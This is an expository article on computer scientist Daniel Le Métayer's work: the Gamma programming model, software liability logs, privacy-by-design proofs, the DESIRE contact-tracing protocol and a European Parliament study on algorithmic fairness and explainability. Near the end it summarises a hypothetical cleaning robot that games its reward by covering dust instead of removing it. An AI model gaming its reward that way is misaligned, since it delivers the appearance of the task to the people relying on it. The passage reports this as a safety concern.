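# Daniel Le Métayer: from formal methods to privacy and algorithmic accountability

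## The career in outline and the Gamma programming model

Daniel Le Métayer is a French computer scientist who moved from programming languages to software security, then to law, privacy and the accountability of algorithmic decisions. He spent most of his career at Inria, the French national institute for research in computer science and automation, where he became a research director. Throughout, he has relied mainly on formal methods, which describe a system in mathematical language so that people can prove its properties or have a machine check them. His later work is about accountability, the obligation to justify one's actions, with the risk of sanctions if the justification is inadequate.

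Of Le Métayer's early work, other computer scientists most readily cite Gamma, a programming model he proposed in 1986 with Jean-Pierre Banâtre, a computer scientist in Rennes. A Gamma program is a set of rules that rewrite a collection of data, much as reactions transform molecules in a solution.

### Posts and teams

Without an official curriculum vitae, this chronology relies on bibliographies, administrative registers and one parliamentary list. The fullest of these sources is dblp's publication record, *Daniel Le Métayer*, which runs from a 1985 paper on the mechanical analysis of program complexity to a 2024 paper on consent, but does not list his posts or degrees. It remains unknown where Le Métayer studied, or when and on what subject he took a doctorate.

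Le Métayer almost certainly did his early research in Rennes, though the evidence is indirect. Banâtre worked there, at the IRISA laboratory, and Pascal Fradet, a frequent co-author from 1989 onwards, was a member of the Lande project at IRISA and Inria Rennes before 2003. INRIA's *On-line Publications* also shows that two works by Fradet and Le Métayer first came out in 1996 as IRISA research reports. Besides Gamma, the papers of these years deal with automatically estimating the resources programs use when they run, compiling functional languages, and detecting errors in programs before they run.

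Le Métayer then worked in industry, at the security company Trusted Logic. The dates of this job are not on record, but dblp, which shows a steady output through the 1990s, lists nothing between a conference volume he edited in 2002 and a paper on security analysis in 2007. *Daniel Le Metayer*, a page on the patent data aggregator Patent Leaderboard, credits him with five patents issued between 2006 and 2013, on subjects such as verifying code for chip cards and loading software securely. The patents fit a job in smart-card security, but they don't establish when he held it, since patents are issued years after the work, and the page doesn't clearly identify Trusted Logic as the employer.

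By about 2008 he was back at Inria, this time in Grenoble, as head of a small group called LICIT (*Legal Issues in Communication and Information Technologies*). According to the French research archive HAL, the group opened on 1 January 2008 and closed or merged on 31 December 2009. Yet the membership list of the National Assembly's commission on law and liberties in the digital age, which sat in 2014–2015, still presents him as LICIT's head. HAL's entry is for a "research team" and the Assembly's list refers to an "exploratory action", which could have outlived the team. More likely, the list repeats an old biographical note, because Inria already had a newer privacy team by 2014, but no document confirms this.

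The list is better evidence about the commission. Christian Paul, a deputy, and Christiane Féral-Schuhl, a former head of the Paris bar, led the thirteen deputies and thirteen outside experts. Most of the experts came from law, business or public administration. The list gives Le Métayer's rank as Inria research director and his speciality as the law of new technologies, which is notable because he trained in compilers.

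The newer team was Privatics, which works on privacy protection. There Le Métayer wrote with Claude Castelluccia, his co-author on the 2019 European Parliament study. RNSR's *PRIVATICS*, the entry in the national register of research units, dates the team's creation to 2013, lists Castelluccia as head from July 2014 to October 2019, and marks the unit closed as of December 2024. However, Boutet, a member of the team, gives "Inria Privatics Research Group" as a current affiliation on a page with news from 2026. Both records could be right if the administrative unit closed but its members kept working together under the same name, although neither record confirms this. Le Métayer was still publishing in 2024, but there is no record of whether he remains in post, has retired or holds an emeritus title.

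### Programs without artificial sequence

To find the largest number in a collection, a programmer usually writes a loop that compares the first number with the second, keeps the larger and moves on to the third. The problem does not require that order. Banâtre, Fradet and Radenac (2004), in *Principles of Chemical Programming*, call this artificial sequentiality, meaning an order that the model of computation imposes and that is unrelated to the program's logic.

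The point mattered in practice in the 1980s, when researchers were looking for ways to program parallel machines. The common approach was to write several threads of control and coordinate them. Berry and Boudol (1992), in *The chemical abstract machine*, summarise Banâtre and Le Métayer's complaint that parallelism should make program design easier, since the programmer no longer has to invent an order of execution, but programming with threads is harder than sequential programming. Banâtre and Le Métayer's remedy was to free the programmer from managing control.

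Gamma does this through its choice of data structure. All data sit in a multiset, a collection without order in which the same element may occur several times. A rule consists of a reaction condition R and an action A, and a program with one rule runs as follows on a multiset M:

> While some elements x1, ..., xn of M satisfy R(x1, ..., xn), replace them by A(x1, ..., xn). When no elements satisfy R, stop; M is the result.

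The definition does not specify which elements react first. If several disjoint groups of elements satisfy the condition, they can all react at the same time.

The maximum program has a single rule: replace x, y by y if x ≤ y. In the multiset {3, 7, 2, 5}, the pair 3 and 7 satisfies the condition and leaves 7, and the pair 2 and 5 does the same and leaves 5. The pairs share no element, so two processors can carry out both reactions at once, which produces {7, 5}. Then 5 and 7 react and leave {7}. The program stops because a single element cannot form a pair. A machine that began with 2 and 3, or handled one pair at a time, would also end with 7. It would still need three reactions, because each removes exactly one element.

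The program always stops with only the largest value left. Each reaction discards a number no larger than one that stays, so the largest value never changes. The multiset shrinks at every step, so the program must stop. It cannot stop with two elements left, because one of any two numbers is less than or equal to the other, so they would react. Banâtre and colleagues write the condition with a strict inequality, which works for a set. But in a multiset that holds the maximum twice, the two copies would never react, and both would remain.

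The prime sieve is almost as brief. It starts from the numbers 2 to N and replaces x, y by y if x is a multiple of y. With N = 10, one round can remove 4 (by reaction with 2), 9 (with 3) and 10 (with 5). A second round removes 6 and 8, leaving {2, 3, 5, 7}. The numbers 2 and 3 slow this down slightly because each can take part in only one reaction per round. Chaudron (1998), in *Separating computation and coordination in the design of parallel and distributed programs*, defines a looser rule that lets several reactions read the same element simultaneously, as long as none of them changes it. A single 2 could then remove 4, 6, 8 and 10 at the same time.

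### Proving that a program sorts

Sorting is a harder test because the result must be ordered and a multiset has no order. Chaudron solves this by storing each value with its position, so the sequence D, C, B, A becomes {(1, D), (2, C), (3, B), (4, A)}. A single rule exchanges the values of two pairs (i, x) and (j, y) whenever they form an inversion, meaning that i < j and x > y.

The program allows many sorting methods. In the example, one valid run exchanges D with A and C with B simultaneously and finishes in a single round, while another exchanges only neighbours and needs six exchanges.

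Chaudron's proof of correctness starts from the stopping condition. Negating the reaction condition gives what holds when a Gamma program stops. Here, the result is that for all positions i < j, the value at i is at most the value at j. This is the definition of a sorted sequence, and the programmer obtains it without reasoning about the intermediate steps.

The proof must also show that the program only rearranges the input values, since a program that replaced every value by A would also end with a sorted sequence. This requires two invariants, statements that hold at the start and that every reaction preserves. Each position occurs exactly once, and each value occurs as often as it did in the input. Both hold at the start by construction, and an exchange preserves them because the rule puts back the positions and values that it took out.

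To show that the program stops, Chaudron counts inversions. A finite sequence has finitely many, and every exchange lowers the count, so the exchanges must end. The drop is obvious when the exchanged values are neighbours, but exchanging a distant pair also affects inversions involving the values positioned between them. If such a value is strictly between the exchanged two in size, it was in inversion with both and is now in inversion with neither. If it lies outside their range, any inversion it gains is offset by one it loses. The exchanged pair itself is now in order, so the total drops.

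This reasoning covers one exchange at a time, but Gamma's attraction is that many can happen at once. Chaudron proves that, for programs of this kind, parallel and one-at-a-time execution can produce exactly the same results, because reactions that do not interfere could equally have happened one after another. A proof about single steps therefore covers every parallel run. This is an advantage over threads, where a programmer has to consider how the steps of different threads may interleave.

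Chaudron's method suits checking a finished program. Banâtre and Le Métayer (1990) had pursued the more ambitious goal of systematically deriving a program from the problem, and applied their approach to sorting, shortest paths and the longest ascending subsequence. In both cases, the program, not the method, limits what can be proved. One example is the rule that removes any two unequal elements. If one value makes up more than half of the multiset, only copies of that value survive, because each reaction removes at most one of them along with a different element. Without such a majority, the result can depend on chance, so applying the rule to {1, 2, 3} may leave any of the three numbers.

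Some steps do have to run in a fixed order, and Gamma needs a way to express this. Tsai (2016), in *The Chemical Abstract Machines (CHAM)*, gives a three-stage program for Fibonacci numbers. The first stage replaces every number x above 1 with x − 1 and x − 2, the second turns each 0 into 1, and the third adds everything up. Starting from 4, the first stage ends in {1, 0, 1, 1, 0}, which becomes five ones and then 5. The stages must not overlap. If addition began too early, the 3 and 2 from splitting 4 could combine into 5, and the answer would be lost. Gamma therefore has an operator for running one program after another has stopped, and the programmer uses it only where the logic requires it.

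### The cost of finding a reaction

Gamma's greatest weakness is that its definition does not specify how a machine finds elements that can react. A multiset of 1,000 elements contains 499,500 possible pairs for a rule with two reactants, and about 166 million triples for a rule with three. When sorting a sequence of 1,000 values, a naive machine also has to check all 499,500 pairs and find no inversion before it can stop.

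Banâtre and Le Métayer, with Anne Coutant, published work on parallel machines for multiset transformation as early as 1988, but few others followed with working systems. According to *A Short Overview of Executing Γ Chemical Reactions*, which describes an implementation for many-core processors, very few runtimes for chemical programming existed, and none offered serious guidance on deployment to a real architecture.

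One reply is that a Gamma program need not specify an execution order. It defines which steps are correct, and someone chooses an efficient order separately. Chaudron's thesis develops this idea into a second language, for coordination, which narrows the choices that the Gamma program leaves open. Because it only removes possible runs, it cannot introduce a wrong result, as long as it lets the program run to its end. The maximum program, for example, can run as a single pass with 999 comparisons for 1,000 numbers. This reply is sound, but a programmer who avoids artificial sequencing when writing the program still has to consider order when making it fast.

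Structured Gamma, which Fradet and Le Métayer published in full in 1998, changes the model itself. In their summary in INRIA's *Abstracts*, they concede that the original language had no way to structure data or specify control. In the new version, the multiset contains addresses, relations between addresses record which ones are neighbours, and reaction conditions can refer to these relations. To sort a list of 1,000 values, a rule need only compare each value with the next one, which leaves 999 pairs to examine instead of 499,500. This is enough because the whole list is in order if every neighbouring pair is. The gain is in the search for pairs to exchange. Each exchange between neighbours does less to sort the list, so the program may need many more of them.

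Once data has structure, a reaction can damage it, for instance by cutting a list in two. Fradet and Le Métayer let the programmer define the permitted shape as a type, using a graph grammar, a set of rules that generates all the graphs of that shape. A type-checking algorithm then proves, before the program runs, that its reactions preserve the shape. They brought the same idea to the C language as "shape types" (1997), which could express that a list is circular or doubly linked, as ordinary type systems could not, without slowing pointer operations. *A distributed implementation of Structured Gamma* (2001) extended the language to machines that exchange messages, with the type check done at compile time.

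Gamma still did not become a language for everyday programming. It clearly succeeds in removing artificial sequencing from the text of a program and from its proof. It only partly removes it from execution, because running a program efficiently depends on an order or a neighbourhood that somebody has to supply.

### The chemical abstract machine and other descendants

Gamma was more influential as an idea than as a tool. The French computer scientists Gérard Berry and Gérard Boudol adopted its chemical metaphor in their chemical abstract machine, or Cham. They credit Banâtre and Le Métayer's language as its origin and repeat the prime sieve as a "simple but striking example".

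They designed the Cham for a different purpose, to explain process calculi, which are small mathematical languages for describing processes that run concurrently and communicate. The standard definitions of these calculi were awkward when two communicating processes were far apart in the written expression, because the rules had to carry each offer up through the expression until the two met. In the Cham, the processes are molecules in a solution and come into contact directly. Suppose one process must communicate on channel a and then on channel b, a second waits on a, and a third waits on b. A "heating" rule breaks the compound expression into three molecules. The first two react on a, which exposes the first process's offer on b, and that offer reacts with the third.

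Gamma alone could not describe private channels, because its multiset has no compartments. Berry and Boudol added membranes, which enclose a smaller solution with its own local reactions, and airlocks, which let one molecule at a time interact with molecules outside the membrane. Airlocks are reversible, so if a molecule finds no partner, the machine can return it to the solution and try another.

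They did not solve the search problem. They wrote that a "magical mechanism" stirs the solution, and left its workings to implementers. They also accepted that a Cham may spend its time heating molecules and cooling them again, reasoning that such a machine searches for reactions as well as performing them. Tsai recounts that Cédric Fournet and Georges Gonthier returned to the problem in 1996, objecting to the missing mixing mechanism and to the complexity of matching molecules against many rules. They gave up free movement through one large solution and tied each reaction to a definite place, where only certain messages arrive. Their join-calculus brought the chemical idea into practical programming through JoCaml, a working extension of the programming language OCaml.

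Other researchers developed Gamma's theory further. In the original model, the rules stand outside the multiset and never change. Banâtre and colleagues showed in 2004 that rules can also be treated as molecules, and they identified what Gamma's reactions add to a minimal chemical calculus. The reactions have a condition, and they take all their elements in one indivisible step. Otherwise, an adding rule and a multiplying rule could each take one of the last two numbers and wait for ever for a second. *The Chemical Reaction Model* (Banâtre, Fradet and Radenac, 2008) extended this work to more general kinds of multiset. Earlier, *Gamma and the chemical reaction model* (Banâtre, Fradet and Le Métayer, 2001) had reviewed fifteen years of work and emphasized unexpected applications. Tsai mentions operating-system kernels, image processing and the description of software architectures.

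By then Le Métayer himself was working on security. In 1994 he had published with Banâtre and Ciarán Bryce on detecting, at compile time, how information flows through a program, and in 1998 he turned to the security of Java with Thomas Jensen and Tommy Thorn. Their 1999 paper, *Verification of Control Flow based Security Properties*, applied formal verification to the order in which the parts of a program call one another, to prove that the program respects a security policy rather than that it computes the right answer.

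## Formal methods applied to legal liability and privacy

Formal verification can show that a program respects a security policy, but it does not settle who pays when software fails. In *Formal Methods as a Link between Software Code and Legal Rules*, Le Métayer (2011) argued that law and technology each give assurances that the other cannot. A law or contract can provide compensation when technical protection fails, and technology can help enforce a legal promise. This only works if designers consider the law early. A system that keeps no usable records can make a legal right impossible to enforce, and a rule drafted without regard to what machines can do is likely to be ineffective.

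Le Métayer proposed formal models as a link between law and computing because both fields use formal language to avoid ambiguity. He compared software with the seven features of a legal system described by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. The first five call for a set of rules that is free of contradiction, understandable, applicable and predictable, which also describes a good software specification. The sixth, publicity, resembles open source code. The seventh is legitimacy, which precision alone does not give a specification. Le Métayer accepted that legal provisions must leave judges some room for interpretation, so a formal model can cover only part of them.

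### From contract clause to verdict

His main test of the idea was LISE (Liability Issues in Software Engineering), a project of lawyers and computer scientists funded by the French national research agency. Software contracts usually limit or exclude the supplier's liability, which gives suppliers little financial reason to verify their products rigorously. The usual defence of these terms is that nobody can define precisely how complex software should behave. The LISE team argued that the parties need to define only the failures that worry them most.

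*Liability in Software Engineering* (Le Métayer, Maarek and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a system, built by three companies, for signing documents on a mobile phone. The phone provider supplies the screen, keyboard and operating system, the application provider supplies the signature application, and the card provider supplies a smart card. An online shop sends a document to the application, which shows it to the customer. If the customer agrees and enters a PIN, the application passes the document and the PIN to the card, which checks the PIN and returns a signature. Every document carries a unique stamp, so the companies can later find all the messages from one transaction.

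Before launch, the companies agree how to divide the cost of two possible complaints:

| Valid complaint by the customer | Error in the log | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| "I saw a different document" | The application showed a document other than the one it received | Application provider |
| "I saw a different document" | No such error | Phone provider |
| "I never saw any document" | The card approved the signature without receiving the right PIN | Card provider |
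| "I never saw any document" | No such error | Phone provider |

The phone provider deals with the customer and compensates them first, then uses these rules to recover the money. It also bears the cost when no listed error appears. *Liability Issues in Software Engineering*, the journal version of the paper, suggests that a provider might accept this in return for a large share of the revenue.

The next step is to translate the clauses into logic. A trace lists the messages in each transaction, with each message's sender, receiver and content, and whether it was being sent or received. The application should send a document to the screen if and only if it received that document from the server. Negating this requirement produces three errors: the application sends a different document, sends nothing, or sends a document when it received none. The complaints are also properties of the trace.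 The complaint "I saw a different document" is valid if the application returned a signature for one document while the screen component received another under the same stamp. A liability function then takes the complaint, the trace and the stamp, and returns the companies that must pay, or none if the trace does not support the complaint.

The team built LogOS to produce the evidence. It records every call between the components on the phone. In a sample entry for stamp 480031, the application calls the screen component to show "doc1" at 08:34:12 and receives the PIN 1234 eleven seconds later. The analyser turns this entry into four trace items: the application sends doc1, the screen component receives it, the screen component sends back approval with the PIN, and the application receives the approval and PIN.

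Suppose the shop had sent doc2 under this stamp and the application had returned a signature for doc2. The customer complains that they saw a different document. The analyser finds that the screen component received doc1 while the signature was for doc2, so the complaint is valid. It also finds that the application received doc2 but showed doc1, so the application provider pays.

### Where the verdict can go wrong

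A small change to this example shows what can happen when the contract does not specify a failure. Suppose the application receives doc1 and shows it, but then asks the card to sign doc2. The complaint is still valid, because the customer saw one document and the signature is for another. But the application showed exactly what it received, so the listed error is absent and the phone provider pays for a fault in another company's software. The analyser has applied the contract correctly, but the contract does not cover this failure.

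Systematically negating requirements would reveal this error only if the companies had first written down that the card must sign the document the customer approved. Le Métayer and colleagues were working on a way to find such omissions through repeated discussion with the parties. Meanwhile, the default rule ensures that someone pays for every valid complaint, though not necessarily the company at fault.

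The function also assigns liability whenever a listed error is present, even if the error did not cause the failure. Le Métayer and two colleagues addressed this in separate work by defining two kinds of causality. An error is a necessary cause if the failure would not have occurred without it, and a sufficient cause if the failure was unavoidable once the error had occurred. They proved that an algorithm can decide both from a trace.

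Control of the logs is a harder problem. In the case study, software on the phone writes the log, and the phone provider, which may have to pay, supplies the operating system on which that software runs. The log is also incomplete because it records what the screen component received, not what the display showed. A faulty display could therefore make an honest customer's complaint look false. The analyser derives both the sending and the receipt of a message from one recorded call, so it cannot detect whether the message changed in transit.

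*Designing Log Architectures for Legal Evidence* (Le Métayer, Mazza and Potet, 2010) argues that a project should plan its evidence from the start. It develops criteria for where to keep logs, given the possible disputes and who might tamper with the records. According to Le Métayer's summary of the main result, if the logs meet these criteria, any conclusive verdict based on them is the same as a verdict based on the real events. This guarantee covers only the kinds of tampering in the model, and the analysis may be inconclusive.

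The companies intend to settle disputes amicably, but if one went to court, a judge could reject the log or the clause. According to *Liability Issues in Software Engineering*, French law at the time let parties use any kind of evidence to prove facts such as how software behaved. One obstacle was the principle that nobody can create their own evidence, but courts increasingly allowed exceptions for computer records. In 2004, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, accepted an airline's own printed list as evidence that a passenger had arrived late. A log that recorded personal data unfairly might still be inadmissible.

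The clauses were probably more vulnerable than the logs. A judge could set aside a limit on liability in cases of intentional fault or gross negligence, or if the limit undermined an essential obligation of the contract. Such rulings were hard to predict. In a dispute between the software company Oracle and its customer Faurecia, the Cour de cassation rejected a liability limit in 2007, but in 2010 it let stand an appeal ruling that upheld the limit. Consumers had much stronger protection, which is one reason the LISE contract binds only the three companies. Neither LISE paper reports a real contract on these terms or a court ruling on such a log, so the case for legal acceptance is based on the project's own analysis.

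### Proving a bill without revealing consumption

The sample log entry contains the customer's PIN. Le Métayer and colleagues acknowledged that a real system could not log PINs outside the card, and that the companies would need a different definition of liability, one that the logs could support. The card provider's liability depends on whether the card received the right PIN, so removing the PIN from the log weakens the evidence against the provider.

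The same conflict arises in privacy by design, which means building personal data protection into a system from the first design choices. One of its principles is data minimisation, which limits collection to the data necessary for a purpose. In *Privacy Architectures*, Antignac and Le Métayer (2014) studied how to reconcile data minimisation with the need to show that a result is correct, using smart electricity meters as their example. The supplier has to know the bill and be sure it is right, but should not learn how much electricity the customer used in each period.

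The bill is the sum, over all periods t, of F(S(Cons_t)), where Cons_t is the consumption in a period, S is the metering function and F is the pricing function. If a household uses 2, 5 and 1 kilowatt-hours in three periods, at prices of 20, 30 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the charges are 40, 150 and 20 cents, for a total of €2.10. The supplier must not see the separate charges either, because it knows the prices and could divide 150 by 30 to recover the 5 kilowatt-hours. The total is safer to disclose because many patterns of consumption give the same total.

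Antignac and Le Métayer describe a design by listing what each component can do, such as hold a value, compute it, receive it, verify a statement or trust another component. In their solution, the meter computes the bill and sends the supplier only the total, with an attestation, a declaration that the meter followed the formula. The supplier verifies that the attestation comes from the meter, which it trusts.

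They then prove three properties:

- The supplier can obtain the bill, because it receives the bill from the meter.
- The supplier cannot obtain any individual reading or charge. The rules of the logic cover every way to acquire a value: a component can hold it from the start, receive it, compute it, request it in a spot check or derive it from other values. None of these applies here.
- The supplier knows that the bill is correct, because it has verified an attestation from a component it trusts. Without that trust, this step of the proof fails.

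Ordinary logics of knowledge are unsuitable for such proofs because they assume that people know every logical consequence of what they know. Anyone who knew the hash of a value, a code computed from it, would then also know the value, although the hash is meant to hide it. Antignac and Le Métayer instead specify what each component can work out. They show that their rules are sound (everything the rules prove is true in the model) and complete (the rules can prove every property that is true in the model and that the logic can express).

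The logic also shows the disadvantages of trusting the meter less. A supplier that did not trust the meter could ask for one reading and check it. It would then learn that reading but only believe that the others were correct, since one of them could still be wrong. In a month with 720 hourly readings, one random check would have a 1 in 720 chance of finding a single false reading.

The meter solution therefore requires the supplier to trust the meter to calculate correctly and the customer to trust it to send only the total. Antignac and Le Métayer suggest adding a device, controlled by the customer, to filter what the meter sends. They also note that meters generally did not calculate bills.

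The proof establishes whether the supplier can obtain a reading, but not how much the supplier can guess. If the price is positive, a bill of zero reveals that every reading was zero, and a very low bill suggests an empty house. The logic does not account for such partial inferences or for information from other sources. It also leaves out rules on deleting data or using it only for a stated purpose, and it does not help with services such as social networks, whose function is to display data rather than calculate a result. It assumes the underlying cryptographic protocols are perfect, so a proof about the design does not show that an implementation is secure.

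### Logs that demonstrate compliance

Minimisation limits what an organisation collects, but people have little control over what happens to the data they hand over. Le Métayer returned to logs with Denis Butin, this time as a way for a data controller, the organisation that collects personal data, to demonstrate that it follows the rules. Inria's privacy programme CAPPRIS (Collaborative Action on the Protection of Privacy Rights in the Information Society) partly funded both this research and the work on privacy architectures.

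A detailed log creates a new store of personal data and may still lack a fact that an auditor needs. *Log Design for Accountability* (Butin, Chicote and Le Métayer, 2013) gives the example of a bank that must send a customer two letters. The letter with the PIN for a new card is due by 28 May, and the letter announcing that the card is ready is due by 30 May. On 29 May, the log shows only that the bank has posted one letter. The bank has complied so far if that letter contained the PIN, but an auditor cannot rule out that it was the announcement and the PIN is late. The remedy is to number each obligation and have every action in the log refer to the obligation it fulfils.

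Butin and Le Métayer (2014), in *Log Analysis for Data Protection Accountability*, went further and removed the values of personal data from the log. In their system, each item of data carries a policy. One example policy allows use only for marketing and statistics in Europe, forbids forwarding, and requires the organisation to delete the data within 180 days and respond to the person's requests within 60 minutes. To check the deletion rule, an auditor needs to know when the organisation received someone's address and when it deleted it, but not the address itself. The log still records whose data the organisation holds and what type it is, which can itself be sensitive, as with health data.

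Other rules need human judgement. A program can check that the stated purpose of each use is on the permitted list, but it cannot tell whether the statement is true, because purpose has no mathematical definition. The log therefore includes a written reason for a human auditor to assess. As with LISE, the analysis is reliable only if the log accurately records what the system did, and here the organisation under examination keeps the log.

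Later research suggests that such checks can work in practice. In *Monitoring the GDPR*, Arfelt, Basin and Debois formalised the parts of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that a machine can monitor, and found violations in log data from industry.

### DESIRE and the choice between phone and server

The COVID-19 pandemic raised, on a much larger scale, the question of who should learn what. Exposure notification apps used Bluetooth to record which phones had been close together, so they could warn people who had been near someone infected. In centralised systems, a server generated the phones' temporary identifiers, compared contacts and sent warnings. In decentralised systems, the phones did this work and the server only published information from infected users.

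The Privatics team had already designed a centralised protocol called ROBERT. *DESIRE* (Castelluccia, Bielova and colleagues, 2020) describes its successor, which moved most operations to the phones. Le Métayer was one of its seven authors. They called the protocol a "third way" because it was meant to avoid the main weakness of each existing approach. A central server could identify users and trace their movements, while a decentralised system published the identifiers of infected people, which other users could exploit for surveillance.

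DESIRE's main innovation is a secret token for each encounter. Phones A and B generate secret numbers x and y and broadcast gˣ and gʸ, where g is a public value. Each phone combines its own secret with the other's broadcast to obtain gˣʸ. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an eavesdropper who hears both broadcasts cannot compute this value. The phones generate new secrets about every 15 minutes.

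Each phone derives the same two tokens from the shared value. Phone A keeps one to check its owner's risk and the other to report an infection, and phone B does the reverse. If A's owner tests positive and consents, A uploads its reporting tokens to the server separately and in random order. When B checks its owner's risk, one of its tokens matches one that A uploaded. Because A uses different tokens for checking and reporting, the server cannot link A's requests to its uploads and reconstruct whom A met.

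The phones generate the identifiers and tokens and store the record of encounters. The server matches tokens, calculates a risk score and replies with 1 for "at risk" or 0 otherwise. It encrypts each user's record with a key that is kept only on the phone, and deletes its own copy after use. Castelluccia and colleagues left scoring on the server so that health authorities could adjust it as the epidemic changed and avoid sending more warnings than the health system could handle. Scoring on the server also hides the details of contacts from other users. *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) agrees that this limits some attacks by users. However, someone who switches on Bluetooth only near one person and later receives a warning still learns that this person was infected.

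The objection that an authority could abuse a central server still applies in part. Castelluccia and colleagues describe how an authority could install Bluetooth devices around a city and exchange tokens with passing phones. When a phone later asked about its risk, the authority could recognise those tokens and work out where the phone had been. Each request carries a permanent identifier, so with enough devices the authority might identify some users. They reply that a malicious authority has easier ways to track people, such as through the mobile network. That is probably true, but the weakness remains. They also propose a variant in which users do not register and the server cannot link their requests, though the phone must then combine separate daily scores.

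DESIRE also requires phones to do more. *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus* (2021), which proposes rival protocols, points out that a contact counts only if the two phones exchange messages in both directions, and that the phone of someone who met an infected person must take part again afterwards.

Unlike the smart meter study, the DESIRE specification assesses privacy through a list of possible attacks, without a formal proof for the system as a whole. It reports no deployment and leaves several practical details, such as how long an encounter must last to count, for later discussion with epidemiologists.

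## The European Parliament study with Claude Castelluccia

A year before DESIRE, Le Métayer wrote a study for the European Parliament with Claude Castelluccia, then head of the Privatics team. In it, he turned from privacy to the question of which decisions algorithms may be used to make about people.

Castelluccia and Le Métayer wrote *Understanding algorithmic decision-making* (2019), a study for the European Parliament on the benefits and risks of algorithmic decision systems (ADS). Eva Kaili, the Greek member who chaired the Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, had requested it, according to *Is algorithmic transparency and accountability necessary and/or feasible?* (Kritikos, 2019). The authors are solely responsible for the study's content, which is not an official position of the Parliament.

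The study is a literature review. The authors used official reports and the press as well as scientific papers, partly because much of the research on explainability was too new to have passed peer review. Most policy reports of the time warned about social risks without discussing the technology, and the authors wanted to fill that gap.

The study covers any algorithm that makes or supports decisions, whether a programmer wrote its rules or it learned them from data. Le Métayer and Castelluccia treat the algorithm's parameters, its context of use and any training data as part of the system. Context matters because the same kind of score needs far more scrutiny when it guides a criminal sentence than when it ranks films.

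### Properties of a system and duties of its operator

Safety, security and privacy are requirements for any software. Castelluccia and Le Métayer add two kinds of requirement for decision systems. Intrinsic requirements are properties of the algorithm, seen as a function from inputs to outputs in its context of use. Fairness, which they define as the absence of undesirable bias, is the main example. Extrinsic requirements concern what people outside the system can understand about the link between its inputs and outputs.

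Transparency and explainability are both extrinsic. Transparency is the availability of the code, design documents, parameters and training data to the public or to chosen parties such as auditors. Explainability is the availability of explanations, which are information beyond the system. A bank can be transparent by giving an auditor its scoring program, without explaining to an applicant that existing debts led to the refusal. It can also give the applicant that explanation without sharing the program.

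Explanations may describe how the system operates, how its results relate logically to its inputs, or what caused a result. They may cover the whole system or a single decision. A doctor using a diagnostic program needs to know its general logic and the reasons for a particular result, while someone refused a loan mostly wants to know why and what would change the decision.

Castelluccia and Le Métayer take their definition of accountability from the computer scientist Reuben Binns. Under this definition, the party owed a justification judges whether it is adequate. The duty to justify falls on people and organisations, so it can apply to both intrinsic and extrinsic requirements. An operator might have to prove that a system does not discriminate, or supply a usable explanation. The study counts both as justifications, which is a broad use of the term. Le Métayer's later work separates justification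 from explanation.

### Three routes to an explanation

The black box approach uses only a system's inputs and outputs, so it works even when the operator refuses to cooperate. One tool, LIME, takes a single case, creates variations of it and records the system's answer to each. It then fits a simple model to those answers, giving most weight to the variations closest to the original. For a diagnosis of flu, the result might show that headache and sneezing counted in favour and the absence of fatigue counted against. LIME can also reveal a right answer reached for a wrong reason, such as when a program recognises a dog by the ball beside it. The simple model is an approximation that holds only near the original case.

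The white box approach analyses the code or the model. For a neural network, one technique starts with the final score and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the neurons according to their contributions. The shares assigned to the inputs show which features mattered most.

With the constructive approach, designers plan for explanations from the start, as in privacy by design. They can use a model that people can read, such as a generalised additive model, whose score is f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₙ(xₙ). Each function depends on one feature, so a doctor can look at a separate curve for age or blood pressure. The basic form cannot capture interactions between features, but an extended version adds selected pairs of features, and its designers tested it on predicting pneumonia risk. Designers can also add a component that explains the results. For a program that rates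 written reviews, this component picks out a short passage and checks that the program would give the same rating from that passage alone.

The constructive approach offers the most reliable explanations, but it needs expertise that many developers lack and comes too late for systems already in use. All three approaches also have to balance accuracy against readability, because a complete account of a complex system would be as hard to follow as the system itself, and an incomplete one can mislead. Le Métayer and Castelluccia cite research on Facebook's explanations of its advertising. These showed users only the most common attribute behind an advert, which was seldom the most informative.

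### When definitions of fairness conflict

Someone must choose a definition of fairness before an auditor can test for it on data. One definition, equalised predictive values, requires that a positive result be right equally often in each group. Another, equalised odds, requires the system to catch the same share of true cases in each group and to wrongly flag the same share of each group's other members. Castelluccia and Le Métayer report a proof by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that no system can satisfy both.

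An example with numbers invented for this report shows why. A bank's system flags loan applicants who are likely to default. Two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 50% of group A and 20% of group B would default. In both groups, 80% of the applicants the system flags would default, and it flags 80% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
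| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. The bank could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% by wrongly flagging 25 people instead of 100. But if it still caught 400 defaulters, 94% of its flags in group A would be correct, compared with 80% in group B, so the predictive values would no longer be equal.

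In general, if p is the share of true cases, c the share of them that the system catches and v the share of flags that are correct, then the false positive rate is

> p/(1 − p) × c × (1 − v)/v

When c and v are the same in both groups, any difference in p produces a difference in false positives. The conflict disappears if the groups have the same share of true cases or the system makes no errors. This qualification is missing from the study's summary of the proof.

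The example also fails a third test, which compares acceptance rates. If the bank refuses everyone it flags, it accepts 50% of group A and 80% of group B. The ratio is 0.63, below the 0.80 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb.

The same conflict arose over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whether they were black or white, but the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. Castelluccia and Le Métayer conclude that experts can define and explain the options, but that choosing between them is a matter of public policy.

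### Accidents in machine learning

On safety, the authors rely on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. An accident here means unintended harmful behaviour that results from a badly chosen goal or a mistake in the learning process.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans offices, which may knock over a vase while crossing the room. If its reward depends on how much dust it can see, it may cover the dust instead of removing it. It has to treat a lost phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but checking all its choices would be impractical. While trying out new actions, it may push a mop into an electrical socket. If it learned its job on factory floors, it may clean an office badly.

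Designers can penalise side effects or forbid dangerous actions, but only those they have foreseen. Castelluccia and Le Métayer therefore call for extensive testing before large-scale use, independent audits and some form of human oversight. They set aside the risk of superintelligent machines as too speculative to be the most useful subject in 2019.

### Who should carry the burden of proof

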